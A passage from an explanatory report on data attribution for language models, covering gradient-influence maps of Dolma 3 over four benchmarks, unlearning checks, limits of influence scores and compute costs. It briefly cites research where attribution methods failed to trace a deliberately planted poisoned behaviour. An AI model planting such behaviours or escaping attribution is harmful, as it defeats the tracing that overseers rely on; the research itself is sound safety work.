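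As in the study of stated confidence, they compared the gradients of documents with those of questions, this time using questions from four benchmarks. A document has positive influence on a question if their gradients point in similar directions, so training on the document should help the model answer the question. They took the document gradients from the base model and the question gradients from the assistant.

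Performance on SocialIQA depended on different bins from performance on the other three benchmarks, which tested science reasoning, scientific knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences. Across the 576 bins, the influence profiles of those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, but with SocialIQA's at 0.22 or less. The most influential bin for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, at 16 standard deviations above the average bin, but it had negative influence on the other three benchmarks. Its documents average 245 words and contain a lot of first- and second-person dialogue, according to Matlin and colleagues' project page.

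They checked the map by unlearning, further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents. Within each topic, they made the base model forget either the most influential documents for a benchmark or randomly chosen ones. On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents lowered accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting random ones. The difference was 0.2 points for both scientific and social-science knowledge, and was not significant for social science. For science reasoning, forgetting the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more. The check therefore clearly supports the map for only one of the four benchmarks. They repeated the study on two other open models and found that unlearning was again selective, but the maps differed, so a map of Dolma 3 can't be assumed to hold for another corpus.

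The method could produce a similar map for hedging. A benchmark question has a correct answer whose probability the researchers can trace, whereas a disposition has none, so they would have to choose a quantity such as

log p(hedged sentence) − log p(plain sentence)

and average its gradient over many pairs of sentences. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, warn that relying on single test examples can bias attribution. The question gradients should also come from the base model if the aim is to explain the base model's hedging, since gradients from an assistant already include the effects of post-training.

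A positive score means that a little more training on a document would push the finished model in a certain direction. It doesn't predict what would have happened if that kind of document had made up 20 percent of the corpus from the start. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reports that one example's influence on another can change sign during training, so scores computed at the end may be wrong for earlier stages. The largest bin is also more than 100,000 times as big as the smallest. Customer-support text about literature may be very influential per document and still account for almost none of the model's behaviour, because the corpus contains so little of it.

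Attribution has also failed when the right answer was known. Li, Li and colleagues found in *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* that even advanced methods could not reliably trace a planted behaviour to the data that caused it. Retraining is a stronger check on attribution than unlearning. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 to the model's DPO data, removed the 30,000 highest-ranked examples or swapped their labels, and reran DPO. Rerunning DPO is practical, but checking a change to the pretraining mixture this way would require a full pretraining run.

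Attribution at this scale also takes a lot of compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 GPU hours, nearly twice as many as a pretraining run in *Alignment Pretraining*, although much of that went into labels and gradients that later studies could reuse. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* cautions that the results are not a simple recipe for adding one kind of text to gain one ability. The results could help a team choose mixtures for a factorial experiment. For example, if dialogue influenced hostile wording far more than encyclopedia entries did, a team that could train only a few base models should vary mainly the share of dialogue.
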